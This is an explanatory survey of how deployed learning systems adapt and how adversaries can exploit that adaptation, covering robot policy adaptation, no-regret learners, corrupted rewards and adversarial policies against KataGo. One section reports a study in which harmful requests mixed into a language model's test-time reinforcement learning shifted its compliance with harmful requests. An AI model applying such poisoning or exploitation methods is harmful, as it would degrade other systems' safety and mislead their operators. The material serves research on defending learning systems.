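1. It makes several altered copies of each image, each one blurred or smoothed in some way.
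2. It compares the features that the model extracts from the original and the copies, and discards the version that agrees least with the others.
3. It combines the remaining predictions, giving more weight to versions that agree, and uses the result both as the answer and as the basis for adaptation.

Smoothing weakens the attacker's alterations in the copies, so an attacked original tends to stand out from them. On three image datasets, SAFER made several adaptation methods more resistant to attack while keeping their accuracy on clean images competitive. However, Koziak and Guo prepared the attacks in advance on a different model. An attacker who knew about SAFER could look for alterations that survive smoothing, and Nguyen and Nguyen report that their attack remained effective against existing defences.

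When a frozen model classifies each image separately, one customer's images cannot change another customer's results, though an attacker can still fool the model with an altered image.

### Models that reward their own majority answer

Some language models keep learning after deployment, using rewards computed from their own answers. In test-time reinforcement learning, the model answers each question many times. The method treats the most common answer as correct, gives every matching answer a reward of 1, and updates the weights. This can improve a model that is usually right, but the reward measures only how often the model gives an answer. If a model gives one of two possible answers 60% of the time, that answer will be the majority among 64 samples about 93% of the time, whether or not it is true.

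Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026), in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens when unwanted prompts enter the stream, which an attacker could cause with only the ability to submit prompts. They trained five small models on competition mathematics questions mixed with requests for harmful content, adding 60 requests for every 100 questions (37.5% of the mixture).

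Training mostly strengthened whichever behaviour was already more common. After training on a mixture that included similar requests, Qwen-1.5B's compliance with one set of harmful requests fell from 36% to 2%. On another set, it rose from 82% to 94%. Training increased refusals more than compliance, probably because refusals end in much the same words and so easily form a majority, whereas harmful answers vary.

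Performance in mathematics got worse in both cases. Llama-3B answered 22.0% of the mathematics questions correctly before this training, 31.5% after training on mathematics alone, and 18.1% after training with one set of harmful requests mixed in. Khattar and colleagues had lengthened the training to make up for the mathematics questions that the other prompts displaced. In their logs, models answered with stock phrases regardless of the question.

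The same harms can occur without an attacker. When Khattar and colleagues added ordinary, harmless instructions instead, Llama-3B's compliance with harmful requests rose from 4% to 20% and its mathematics score ended at 16.9%. They suggest that rewarding the model for following instructions made it more willing to follow any instruction.

They also tried a filter that gave no reward unless the majority answer was a number. In one test, the filter prevented both effects when harmful requests were simply mixed in. It failed against prompts that Khattar and colleagues built to exploit this kind of training, because the model's answers to them still yielded a number. The models had at most 8 billion weights, so these effects may differ in size in the much larger models companies now deploy.

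### Profiting from a no-regret learner

An opponent can also gain from a learner without falsifying anything. Its actions determine which of the learner's actions earn high rewards, and therefore which ones the learner comes to prefer. Many no-regret algorithms are "mean-based", meaning they nearly always choose the action with the highest total reward so far.

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) gives a game that shows the danger. The opponent chooses a row and the learner chooses a column. Each cell lists the opponent's payoff first and the learner's second, and 0.1 stands for a small positive number.

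| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The usual benchmark is the Stackelberg value, which *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) describes as the most the opponent can obtain by playing a fixed strategy against a strategic learner. Here it is 0. If the opponent plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Middle, and the opponent loses 2. If the opponent plays Bottom half the time or less, it gets at most 0 on average whether the learner plays Left or Right.

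The opponent can do much better by changing its play partway through. Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the learner always picks the column with the highest total so far:

- **Rounds 1 to 500.** The opponent plays Top. The learner settles on Left, whose total reaches 50, while Middle's falls to −500. The opponent earns nothing.
- **Rounds 501 to 550.** The opponent switches to Bottom. Left now loses 1 a round, and its total falls back to 0.
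- **Rounds 551 to 1,000.** The learner moves to Right, whose total is 0. Middle would now pay it 1 a round, but Middle's total is still recovering from the first half and only catches up at the end. The opponent earns 2 in each of these 450 rounds, or 900 altogether.

The learner finishes with a total of 0, which is also the most it could have earned by playing any single column throughout. Its regret is therefore zero, even though it could have earned 550 by playing Left in the first half and Middle in the second. Dynamic regret would count that loss. In longer games with a smaller payoff in place of 0.1, the opponent's average payoff approaches 1 per round. The opponent has to know the payoffs, but the same plan works against any mean-based learner.

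Deng and colleagues also show when this exploitation fails. In the long run, the opponent cannot beat the Stackelberg value if the learner has only two actions, so a no-regret robot with two routes is safe from it. The same holds in constant-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, and against learners with no swap regret. Swap regret compares what the learner earned in all the rounds where it chose one action with what another action would have earned in those rounds. In the example, the learner chose Right 450 times, and Middle would have earned 450 more. A learner that kept its swap regret low would have switched.

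Under mild conditions, an opponent can secure about the Stackelberg value against a single no-regret learner by playing a fixed strategy. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives a game with two learners in which the opponent earns less than that value.

Finding the best plan can also be difficult. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) proves that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm for playing against a mean-based learner can always get within a certain fixed amount per round of the best plan's payoff. This gives the learner little protection in practice, because an opponent can profit from a plan that is far from the best, and the plan above needs only a single switch.

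In zero-sum games, where the two players' payoffs add up to zero, the learner's regret bound limits how much an opponent can gain beyond the game's value, which is what each side can secure by perfect play. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis describe two ways to gain within that limit. An opponent can profit while the learner is slow to abandon bad actions, and this gain scales with 1/η, where η is the learner's step size. It can also profit from the learner's delayed reactions to changing play, and this gain scales with ηT, where T is the number of rounds. Changing the step size therefore reduces one scale and increases the other. Over 10,000 rounds, a step size of 0.01 makes both 1/η and ηT equal to 100, while a step size of 0.1 makes 1/η 10 and ηT 1,000, and a step size of 0.001 does the reverse.

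### When exploration leaks

An agent that keeps learning has to try different actions, and an adversary who can predict these trials can mislead it. For example, a delivery company might send out slightly more or fewer robots each day to see whether its costs fall. If a competitor on the same street learns of each trial in advance, it can crowd the street whenever the company tests a larger fleet. The company will then conclude that larger fleets are expensive.

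Tang, Abdelgalil and Poveda (2026), in *The Deceptive Bandit Problem*, analyse this mathematically. A learner adds a small random nudge to its action, observes its cost and estimates the slope, the direction in which cost rises. If the opponent's own actions partly follow that nudge, the learner's average estimate becomes, for a single adjustable quantity,

estimated slope = true slope + cΓ × (effect of the opponent's action on the learner's cost)

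where Γ measures how closely the leaked signal tracks the nudge and c how strongly the opponent responds to it. The error persists however long the learner continues, so it settles on the wrong action. The opponent needs neither an exact signal nor access to the learner's cost measurements.

In one simulation, two players divided demand between two shared resources, and one player, the deceiver, received a noisy signal about the other's exploratory nudges 75% of the time. The deceiver's long-run cost fell by about 1.15, and the simulation's cost formulas imply that the victim's rose by about 0.8. Three countermeasures restored nearly normal learning: delaying the leaked signal by one round, randomly reversing the nudge after the leak, and drawing a new nudge after the leak. All three prevent the opponent from using the leaked signal to predict what the learner will do next, so an operator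 should keep an agent's exploration private until it acts.

### Safe exploitation in games

A player can also learn about its opponents while limiting what it might lose if they are setting a trap. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) describes safe opponent exploitation as trying to profit from an opponent's mistakes while guaranteeing at least the value of the game in expectation.

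Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, relax this guarantee by a chosen budget. Their agent starts from an equilibrium strategy, which secures the game's value against any opponent. It counts the opponent's actions and treats a departure from equilibrium as real only when the statistical evidence is strong. It then computes a strategy that exploits this departure but hedges in case the opponent plays differently. Before using the strategy, it calculates the most a perfect opponent could win against it. If that exceeds the budget, the agent discards the strategy and tries a more cautious one.

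The guarantee holds even against an opponent who knows the strategy and adapts to it. If the agent's model of the opponent is wrong, the agent may gain less, but its expected loss cannot exceed the budget, because the final check does not use the model. In Leduc hold'em, a small poker game, the method gained 6.2 times as much as one that waited for enough evidence to exploit the opponent fully. A simpler mixture of equilibrium play and full exploitation, built from the same evidence, could have lost 13.6 times the budget.

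The budget applies to every hand, so an opponent who keeps finding the worst case could win that amount repeatedly. The check also requires complete rules and a game small enough to search in full. Jeary and Turrini note that methods for computing equilibria do not scale to no-limit Texas hold'em, and they propose measuring safety against the worst-case payoff of the player's own approximate strategy instead. A delivery company has no complete set of rules for how its streets behave. It could use a simulator to limit how far a new policy's performance may fall below the frozen policy's, but that limit would be only as reliable as the simulator.

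### Repeated attacks on frozen policies

An attacker has unlimited time to study a frozen policy. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack on one such policy, the Go program KataGo, that makes it lose a large ring-shaped group of stones. The attack works even when KataGo uses up to ten million visits, or steps of search, on each move, and one of the researchers learned to carry it out without a computer. The attacking program loses to amateur players, so its success against KataGo comes from a specific flaw in KataGo.

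*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first was already in place, because KataGo's developers had added positions from the attack to its training. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which an attacker learned to beat the program and the program then learned to beat the attacker. For the third, they trained a new program with a different kind of neural network. They trained new attackers against a frozen copy of each defended program.

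| Defence | New attacker's win rate | Defender's visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions, December 2023 version | 91% | 512 |
| Training on attack positions, May 2024 version | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of retraining, last attacker in the series | 42% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of retraining, separate attacker | 81% | 512 |
| Different kind of network | 78% | 65,536 |

Retraining did help in the nine-round experiment. The program quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against each attacker it trained on, and it usually kept beating the earlier ones. Retraining also made some new attacks harder, since the attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. But the program did not learn a general defense against the ring. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on it, which human players find easy to handle, and the 81% attacker needed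 less than 5% of the computing power used for the program it beat.

These results favour attackers when the defender is not updated. Suppose a strategy wins 91% of its games against a frozen program, or 910 out of 1,000. If the developers retrain the program after the first 100 games and the new version loses only 5% of the remaining 900, the attacker wins 91 + 45 = 136 games and then has to find another strategy. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them, so a defender who notices defeats promptly may be able to keep up. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update the program while attackers are still searching for a weakness, but they did not test any.

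Go is an unusually favourable setting for such updates. The rules determine who won, so an opponent cannot falsify the reward. The game is also zero-sum, so an opponent cannot steer a true no-regret learner as in Deng and colleagues' table, but that guarantee does not extend to a large neural network that learns from its defeats. Outside games, the people who expose a policy's flaws may also control the feedback it would learn from, as when a competitor both blocks a robot's path and rates its deliveries.

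## Adapting when no reward can be observed

Many deployed robots receive no reward, because a reward that a simulator computes exactly may require special sensors or a human observer to measure in the real world. Test-time adaptation lets these robots keep learning from their observations and their models' outputs. Because it uses no rewards, corrupted rewards do not affect it.

An agent that cannot observe reward still needs something to optimise, so the designer has to choose a substitute. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including the model's confidence, the agreement between its answers to altered copies of an input, and its accuracy at reconstructing that input. None of these measures true reward, so adaptation helps only if improving the substitute also improves the true reward, which depends on what has changed.

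### Self-supervised policy adaptation

The approach began in image recognition. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces it to a 2020 method that adjusted a classifier on each unlabelled test image by rotating the image and training the network to recognise the rotation. *Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation During Deployment* (Hansen, Jangir and colleagues, 2021) brought the idea to reinforcement learning.

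The policy network has an encoder, which turns camera images into features, and an action head, which turns features into actions. An auxiliary head shares the encoder and uses the features of two successive images to predict which action the agent took between them. The agent's recorded actions supply the correct answers, so this training needs no reward. In a navigation task with only a few possible actions, the auxiliary head instead predicted how an image had been rotated.

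During training, the network minimises both errors together:

J(θₐ, θₑ) + αL(θₛ, θₑ)

J is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss, L is the error of the auxiliary prediction, and α here sets the importance of the auxiliary task. The weights θₑ, θₐ and θₛ belong to the encoder, the action head and the auxiliary head. After deployment there is no reward, so the agent makes one update at every step to reduce L alone. This changes the encoder and the auxiliary head but not the action head. If somebody repaints the room, the encoder can learn to find the robot's movements in the new images, and the old action head can keep using its features.

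The choice of auxiliary task matters because a network trained to predict the next features, instead of the action, could reach zero error by mapping every image to the same constant. The action head would then receive no information about the image.

The method improved performance in 31 of 36 test environments. With randomly changed colours, updating the network raised a simulated walker's return from 406 to 468 and a simulated cheetah's from 121 to 159. The method also helped a real robot arm, trained in simulation, to reach for and push objects under flashing disco lights. However, training on varied colours in advance sometimes worked better, giving the walker a return of 594.

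The method does not force the encoder's new features to remain usable by the action head. Even so, it improved performance on six of seven tasks in episodes ten times as long. Hansen and colleagues suggest this is because the agent continues with an objective it had already learned alongside the reward.

*Scouting the Dynamics Gap* (2026) applies a similar idea to changed dynamics. The policy takes an extra input, a list of numbers representing the agent's belief about the physical properties of its surroundings. During deployment, the agent adjusts only these numbers, not the network weights, to better predict the outcomes of its recent actions. This cannot overwrite the trained skills, and resetting the numbers restores the original behaviour.

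### The critic as a stand-in for reward

Predicting actions or their outcomes does not show which outcomes are good. The agent's critic estimates this, but engineers usually discard it before deployment. Alfarra, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies*, keep it. Their critic Q(o, a) estimates the total future reward from taking action a after observation o. They freeze the critic and adjust the actor so that its actions get higher estimates. They call this basic method QMAX, and its loss is

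L(θ) = −(1/B) Σ Q(oᵢ, π_θ(oᵢ))

where B is the number of stored observations in the update and π_θ(oᵢ) is the action that the current policy would take after observation oᵢ. Minimising the loss raises the average estimate. The critic must rely on the same sensors as the actor. Many robotics teams instead give the critic extra information from the simulator, which a deployed robot would lack.

The full method, TEMPO, adds two things to QMAX. One is an entropy bonus. The critic predicts a probability distribution Z over possible returns, with mean Q, and TEMPO maximises Q + λH(Z), where H is entropy and λ is 0.5. Suppose the critic gives a long stride a mean of 6.0 with an entropy of 0.1, and a short stride a mean of 5.8 with an entropy of 1.2. QMAX chooses the long stride, while TEMPO scores the two at 6.05 and 6.40 and chooses the short one. The bonus is meant to stop the actor from choosing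 actions because of high estimates in which the critic is overconfident. But between two actions with the same expected return, TEMPO favours the less certain one, which may be unwise for a robot that is expensive to repair.

The other addition is a selective memory. QMAX stores the most recent observations, whereas TEMPO favours those with low estimated values, such as moments when the robot slips. It gives each observation a score:

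S(o) = 1 / (Q(o, π_θ(o)) + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Observations with estimates of 10, 5 and 2 score about 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. TEMPO subtracts the lowest score in memory from each, which leaves 0, 0.1 and 0.4, and samples in proportion to these results. A draw picks the worst observation about 80% of the time. The formula works as intended only if the estimates are positive. TEMPO would discard an observation with an estimate of −2 first, because it would score −0.5.

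The complete loop is short:

1. The robot reads its sensors and acts.
2. It scores the observation. If the memory is full, the new observation enters only if its score is higher than the lowest one there, which it then replaces.
3. Every 128 steps, the robot draws 2,000 of the 16,000 stored observations and makes one small update to the actor.
4. It carries on with the updated actor and the same critic.

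The memory takes up about 3 megabytes, so all of this can run on the robot.

### How much TEMPO recovers

Alfarra and colleagues tested three simulated robots: the four-legged Go1 and Go2 and the humanoid G1. In the main experiments, the policies learned to walk on flat ground, without domain randomisation. The researchers then attached a weight to one calf or to the torso, or made the ground rocky or slippery. They used rewards only to score the robots. The table shows average returns for Go2, which earned 25.6 under its training conditions.

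| Change | No adaptation | QMAX | TEMPO | Lost return that TEMPO recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 kg on calf | 15.3 | 16.5 | 17.9 | 25% |
| 5 kg on calf | 13.0 | 14.4 | 16.0 | 24% |
| 5 kg on torso | 17.5 | 19.7 | 21.5 | 49% |
| 7.5 kg on torso | 12.7 | 15.4 | 17.6 | 38% |
| Rocks up to 7.5 cm | 14.0 | 16.6 | 18.0 | 34% |
| Rocks up to 10 cm | 7.0 | 9.0 | 11.5 | 24% |

The last column may understate the recovery, because even an ideal policy might not reach 25.6 with a heavy load or on rocks.

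The paper's abstract gives a maximum improvement of 80% and its introduction gives 50%, but its tables contain larger gains. With 5 kg on the torso and rocky ground together, Go2's return rose 87%, from 7.8 to 14.6. The humanoid's return rose 85%, from 10.0 to 18.5, with 5 kg on its torso. An appendix lists the Go2 result as 14.0 instead of 14.6, a gain of 79%, which may explain the figure in the abstract. For Go2 with a single change, the largest gain in the tables is 64%, on the roughest ground, and it recovers only about a quarter of the lost return. Percentage gains look large here because the unadapted robot's return was so low.

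TEMPO also helped policies trained with domain randomisation, and a policy with a built-in mechanism for adapting to new dynamics. After a series of increasingly severe changes, the adapted Go2 policies performed as well as the original as soon as normal conditions returned, so there was no sign of forgetting.

In the physical test, the researchers bolted weight plates to the front and rear left calves of a real Go2. The robot adapted for four minutes using its own processor. They compared the adapted and original policies on five walking commands, with five three-second trials of each. The score measured how closely the robot matched the commanded speed, with a maximum of 150. The average rose from 89.8 to 98.7, or about 10%. Walking backwards at medium speed improved most, from 98.7 to 113.5, while walking forwards at the same speed improved only from 93.2 to 95.2. The paper gives no score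 for the real robot without weights, so we can't tell how much of the lost performance it recovered.

### When the critic misleads

The critic learned its estimates under the old conditions, so raising them need not raise true reward. Suppose the delivery robot's critic learned on dry pavement that driving at x km/h is worth 10 − (x − 5)², which makes 5 km/h the best speed. The robot then meets conditions that produce unfamiliar wheel readings, and its frozen actor happens to choose 3 km/h. The critic's estimates have not changed, but the true values depend on what caused the readings:

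| Speed | Critic's estimate | True value with a heavy load | True value on ice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 km/h | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 km/h | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 km/h | 10 | 7 | −1 |

QMAX pushes the speed towards 5 km/h in both cases. With a heavy load, this helps at first, but then the robot overshoots the best speed and loses what it gained. On ice, every increase makes performance worse, and the robot would have done better with its frozen policy. The critic's estimate rises from 6 to 10 in both cases, so an operator cannot use it as evidence of recovery.

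The example also shows why QMAX can work with an inaccurate critic. The estimates for the heavy load are wrong at every speed, but they correctly rank 4 km/h above 3 km/h. The method needs the critic to keep pointing towards better actions near the current one as the policy changes.

Alfarra and colleagues' results suggest that their critic usually met this condition. In one test, they added a penalty for moving away from the original policy. With 4 kg on the calf, the return fell steadily from 16.8 without the penalty to 15.6 with the strongest one. If the critic had been moving the policy in the wrong direction, the penalty should have raised the return.

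TEMPO's additions offer limited protection against a misleading critic because both depend on that critic. The critic may be confident in a wrong estimate or uncertain about a harmful action. If it overrates fast driving on ice, the memory will also tend to leave out the moments the robot most needs to learn from. Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge that adaptation may suffer if the critic is badly wrong. Engineers can look for this problem before deployment by simulating a range of changes and checking whether the actions the critic rates higher earn more reward.

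### Learning from a plan made before the change

A robot may also have a record of the actions it planned before its observations deteriorated. Lee, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution*, use this record in their adaptation method, SALT. One such model, SmolVLA, plans 50 actions at a time, carries out the first eight and then makes a new plan from the latest images. The other 42 actions in the old plan cover the same period as the start of the new one. If the camera blurs between the two plans, the old one is still based on a clear view. SALT updates the policy so that its plan from the blurred image moves closer to the old plan. The unexecuted part of each revised plan then becomes the target for the next update.

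In simulated handling tasks where blur or fog appeared partway through, SmolVLA's average success rate was 43.9% without adaptation and 53.2% with SALT, compared with 71.5% on clear images. SALT recovered about a third of the loss. On a real robot arm, it raised average task progress from 0.49 to 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Further tests showed that the improvement depended on learning from an earlier plan made from a clear view. When the model learned from its current plan instead, its success rate was 42.9%, slightly worse than with no adaptation. When the images were corrupted from the start, SALT made almost no difference (32.9% against 32.5%) because there was no plan from a clear view to learn from. The later updates also helped, since the success rate still reached 48.9% when only the update at the moment of the disruption was skipped.

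Relying on the old plan is also a limitation. If somebody moves a cup while the camera is blurred, SALT pulls the robot towards the cup's old position.

### Correcting the input

When only the images have changed, a system can repair them and leave the policy unchanged. Fang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations*, train a repair network on pairs of clean and artificially damaged images. In simulation, the network chooses one of nine specialised components for each frame, repairs the damage, blanks out the background and passes the result to the controller. Neither the repair network nor the controller learns after deployment.

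The tests covered eight simulated tasks and seven kinds of damage, such as rain, motion blur and low light, which changed repeatedly within an episode. The damage cut the average return of a DreamerV3 controller from 769 to 562, and repair raised it to 730, recovering 81% of the loss. Results varied greatly between tasks. The cheetah's return rose from 13 to 699, close to its clean score of 749, but when a robotic finger had to spin an object, repair recovered only 6 of the 60 points lost. On two tasks with a real arm, successes rose from 3 out of 40 to 35 under motion blur, and from none to 33 in a dim room with added image noise.

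These recoveries are much larger than TEMPO's, but the repair network had trained on the same seven kinds of damage. On six kinds it had not trained on, the controller kept between 70% and 97% of its clean return. On five tasks with distracting video backgrounds, Fang and colleagues' system averaged 797, compared with 183 for Hansen and colleagues' 2021 method. But the repair network had again trained on distractions of this kind, whereas the older method assumed no knowledge of the change.

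Repairing images can also introduce errors. *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs* (2026) found that a restoration network brought a large robot model to within 1–3% of its clean performance, but smaller models were more sensitive to the subtle differences left by restoration. The paper suggests repairing images only after detecting corruption. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) tested simple image restoration when sensor noise began mid-task, both with the repair always on and with a quality check that left good images unchanged. Restoration improved success under noise and had little overall effect on undisturbed runs.

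*DC4L* (Lin, Jang and colleagues, 2023), an earlier system for image classifiers, checks whether its substitute objective is likely to work. It uses reinforcement learning to choose a series of adjustments that make a batch of damaged images statistically more similar to the training images, which raised average accuracy by up to 14%. Greater similarity does not always mean greater accuracy, so a separate classifier predicts whether the two are related for the current batch, and the system stops adjusting if they are not. QMAX has no comparable check on its critic.

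### Retrying after a failure

A robot that can tell when it has failed may be able to try again. Hao, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *FAR*, study robot arms that learned tasks such as opening a door or stacking blocks from a small number of demonstrations. After a failure, the arm returns to its starting position, but the objects stay where they are. The system then prepares for another attempt:

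1. It finds the points in the failed attempt where the estimated value fell most and treats the actions there as likely mistakes. To limit overestimates in unfamiliar situations, its value estimates rely mainly on actions found in the training data.
2. It samples other actions from the policy, keeps those that differ moderately from the mistakes, and selects the ones with the highest estimated value.
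3. It makes ten small updates that favour these alternatives over the mistakes.
4. The arm tries again, with small random variations in its movements.

In simulation, the arm had up to five attempts. The table gives average success rates on two sets of tasks.

| Method | ManiSkill and RoboSuite | RoboMimic |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 47.0% | 52.2% |
| Repeated attempts with an unchanged policy | 59.1% | 64.9% |
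| Repeated attempts with failure-aware updates | 63.4% | 70.9% |

About 70% of the improvement came from just trying again. Still, if the attempts had been independent, at least one of five would have succeeded about 95% of the time on the tasks in the first column. The unchanged policy fell far short of this, partly because it tended to repeat its mistakes. A failed attempt may also leave the objects in a harder position.

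The updates need good alternatives as well as mistakes to avoid. In a separate comparison, the full method succeeded 74.9% of the time, an unchanged policy 68.3%, and a version that learned only to avoid its mistakes 61.3%.

Unlike the other methods here, failure-aware retry needs to know whether each attempt succeeded. Hao and colleagues rely on environment feedback and time limits, and acknowledge having no principled way to detect failure. A success signal is a simple form of reward, so a faulty sensor could lead the robot to avoid actions that had worked. Retrying also doesn't help when the first failure is irreversible, such as dropping a parcel under a lorry.

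### Changed goals and false observations

Methods that adapt from observations alone cannot detect a change in what people want. If a company decides that its robots must avoid a playground, the streets look the same, and the critic still gives a high value to the route past it. If engineers changed the actor to avoid the playground but kept the old critic, further QMAX updates could undo the correction and push the robot back towards its former route. A new goal therefore requires a new critic, or a fixed rule that the updates cannot alter.

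The same applies to any loss of true reward that leaves no trace in the observations.

False observations are a more direct threat, since these methods have nothing else to learn from. Besides the poisoning attacks on shared services described earlier, TEMPO's memory creates a risk that Alfarra and colleagues did not test. False observations with low estimated values would enter the memory easily, appear often in updates and stay until observations with lower estimates replaced them. Clearing the memory would not reverse their effect on the actor's weights. A repair network that never updates its weights avoids this problem.

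## Learning from rewards when some are false

An agent has to use rewards to learn about changes that its observations do not show, so it needs a rule for how much each reported reward should change its behaviour.

### Choosing a learning speed

Suppose the delivery robot scores each trip 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and judges a route by the average score of its last w trips on it. Trips on the route succeed 80% of the time, and the robot stops using the route when the average drops below 0.5.

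If building work cuts the true success rate to 0.4, each new trip replaces a result that averages 0.8 with one that averages 0.4. After k trips, the expected average over the last w trips is 0.8 − 0.4k/w, which falls below 0.5 once k exceeds 0.75w. An attacker who changes reported successes to failures lowers the average by 1/w each time, so they must falsify just over 0.3w reports to bring it below 0.5.

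| Results averaged (w) | Trips before the robot reacts to the real fall | False reports that drive it away |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | just over 15 | just over 6 |
| 200 | just over 150 | just over 60 |

If the robot averages ten times as many results, an attacker needs ten times as many false reports, but the robot also takes ten times as long to react. At any window length w, each false report the robot can withstand adds two and a half trips of delay, so changing w alone cannot improve the trade-off. A very short window also causes mistakes without an attacker. With w = 20, about 6 windows in 10,000 average below 0.5 by chance even though the route has not become worse.

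A longer window protects against a fixed number of false reports but not against a fixed share of them. If an attacker can turn more than 30% of all reports from success to failure, the average eventually drops below 0.5, however long the window w is. For this reason, some guarantees measure corruption as a total amount, C, and others as a fraction, ε.

### Averages that resist extreme values

Some false rewards stand out because they are far outside the usual range. Suppose the robot receives graded scores spread evenly between 0.6 and 1, so their mean is 0.8. If a fault replaces ten of 100 scores with −5, the mean falls to (90 × 0.8 − 10 × 5)/100 = 0.22.

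An agent that knows scores lie between 0 and 1 can move any value outside that range to the nearest limit. Each −5 then becomes 0, and the mean rises to 0.72. *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) uses this step to limit how large a false reward can be.

A trimmed mean does better here. It discards the ten lowest and ten highest scores and averages the other 80. This removes all the false scores, along with the ten best true ones, and gives a result of about 0.78. The agent doesn't need to know the range of scores, only an upper limit on how many may be false.

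Trimming fails when false values look ordinary. If every report is either a success or a failure, a false failure looks exactly like a true one. Suppose an attacker turns 31 of the robot's 80 successes into failures, which leaves 49 successes and 51 failures. Trimming ten of each leaves 39 and 41. Removing equal numbers cannot change which is more common, so trimming does not increase the number of reports the attacker must change to push the average below 0.5.

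Trimming can also temporarily hide a real change. If the route's score truly drops from 0.8 to 0.1, the trimmed mean of the last 100 scores barely moves until the eleventh low score arrives. Genuine rewards may also include rare extremes. *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026) gives guarantees for learners that receive both false rewards and extreme genuine ones.

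*Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* builds a trimmed mean into Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the total future reward of each action in each state. For every pair of state and action, the method stores all the rewards so far. It uses half of them to find the cut-off values, then averages those in the other half that lie between the cut-offs. If the result is implausibly far from zero, it uses zero instead. With high probability, the error in an average reward is at most

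constant × σ × (√ε + √(log(8/δ)/M))

where σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, ε the fraction of false ones, M the number of rewards and δ the chance that the limit fails. More data shrinks the second term but not the first. Cutting ε from 4% to 1% only halves the first term. The size of the false rewards does not appear at all, so a report of −5,000 can do no more lasting harm than a report of −5.

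The paper also proves that no method can avoid an error of order σ√ε. The proof uses two tasks with different true rewards, and attacks that make the observed rewards identical, so that no method can tell the tasks apart, as with the delivery robot's two worlds. But when an action always earns the same true reward in the same state, σ is zero, and the median is exactly right as long as fewer than half of the reports are false.

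Rarely tried actions weaken the guarantee for the agent's value estimates. If the least common pair of state and action becomes half as common, the limit on the harm from corruption doubles. The method also averages all past rewards and assumes that the true rewards never change, which is a more serious drawback for a deployed agent. If a robot's success rate is 0.8 over its first 1,000 trips and then drops to 0.4, it needs more than 3,000 further trips before its average falls below 0.5.

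Robust averages also suit periodic retraining. Pollatos, Mandal and Radanovic (2025), in *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, study retraining in an environment that reacts to the policy, as when recommendations change users' tastes. In each round, an attacker may have falsified a fraction ε of the records. Pollatos and colleagues compute the training updates with robust averages and prove that repeated retraining settles near a stable policy, one that is optimal in the environment it produces. The remaining error is proportional to √ε. The proof requires a limit on how strongly the policy can affect the environment.

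### Regret that grows with corruption

*Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) defines the total corruption in a bandit problem, C, as the sum over all rounds of the largest change the attacker makes to any option's reward in that round. For example, turning successes into failures in 60 rounds gives C = 60.

They also show how little corruption a standard algorithm can tolerate. One common method tries every option in turn and stops using any whose average reward is clearly lower than another's. It makes most of these decisions within a number of rounds proportional to log T, where T is the total number of rounds. An attacker who corrupts those early rounds can make the algorithm permanently drop the best option. Since log T rises only from 9 to 14 as T goes from ten thousand to a million, the attacker needs to corrupt few rounds even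 in a long deployment. A clean-trained agent that restarts exploration whenever it suspects a change gives an attacker the same opportunity.

Their remedy is to run several copies of the algorithm at different speeds. The fast copies choose an option early, and false rewards can easily mislead them. The slow copies take part in only a few randomly chosen rounds, so they receive little corruption. For example, if the total corruption C is 64 and a copy acts in one round out of 64, it receives about one unit of corruption on average. When a slow copy rules out an option, the faster copies drop it too. The method works without knowing C. Ignoring constants and logarithms, corruption adds regret of about KC/Δ for each inferior option, where K is the number of options and Δ is the gap between that option's average reward and the best one.

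*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) removed the division by Δ from the extra regret, and its algorithm also works without knowing C. With two options, Δ = 0.1 and C = 100, the extra regret falls from the order of 2,000 to the order of 200.

Some loss in proportion to C is unavoidable. Suppose one route truly succeeds 80% of the time and another 50%, and an attacker has a budget of 31. The attacker can lower the better route's reported success rate by 0.31 for 100 rounds, which makes it look slightly worse than the other. A learner that trusts the reports takes the wrong route for up to 100 rounds and loses up to 30 expected successes. *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems* (Ito, 2021) uses attacks that shrink the apparent gap between options in this way to prove limits on what any learner can achieve.

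### Attackers who see the action first

The harm also depends on when the attacker acts. A weak adversary has to decide how to corrupt the reward for every option before the learner chooses one, while a strong adversary sees the choice first. For example, a competitor could watch which street the robot takes and then file a false complaint.

The difference matters because many algorithms scale up the rewards of rarely chosen actions. If the robot tries the courtyard on one trip in 100, the algorithm multiplies that trip's reward by 100 to account for the trips when the robot went another way. A strong adversary can wait for that trip, and a single false success then adds 100 to the courtyard's estimated total. A weak adversary who falsifies the courtyard's reward in advance will usually have no effect, since the robot goes there on only 1% of trips.

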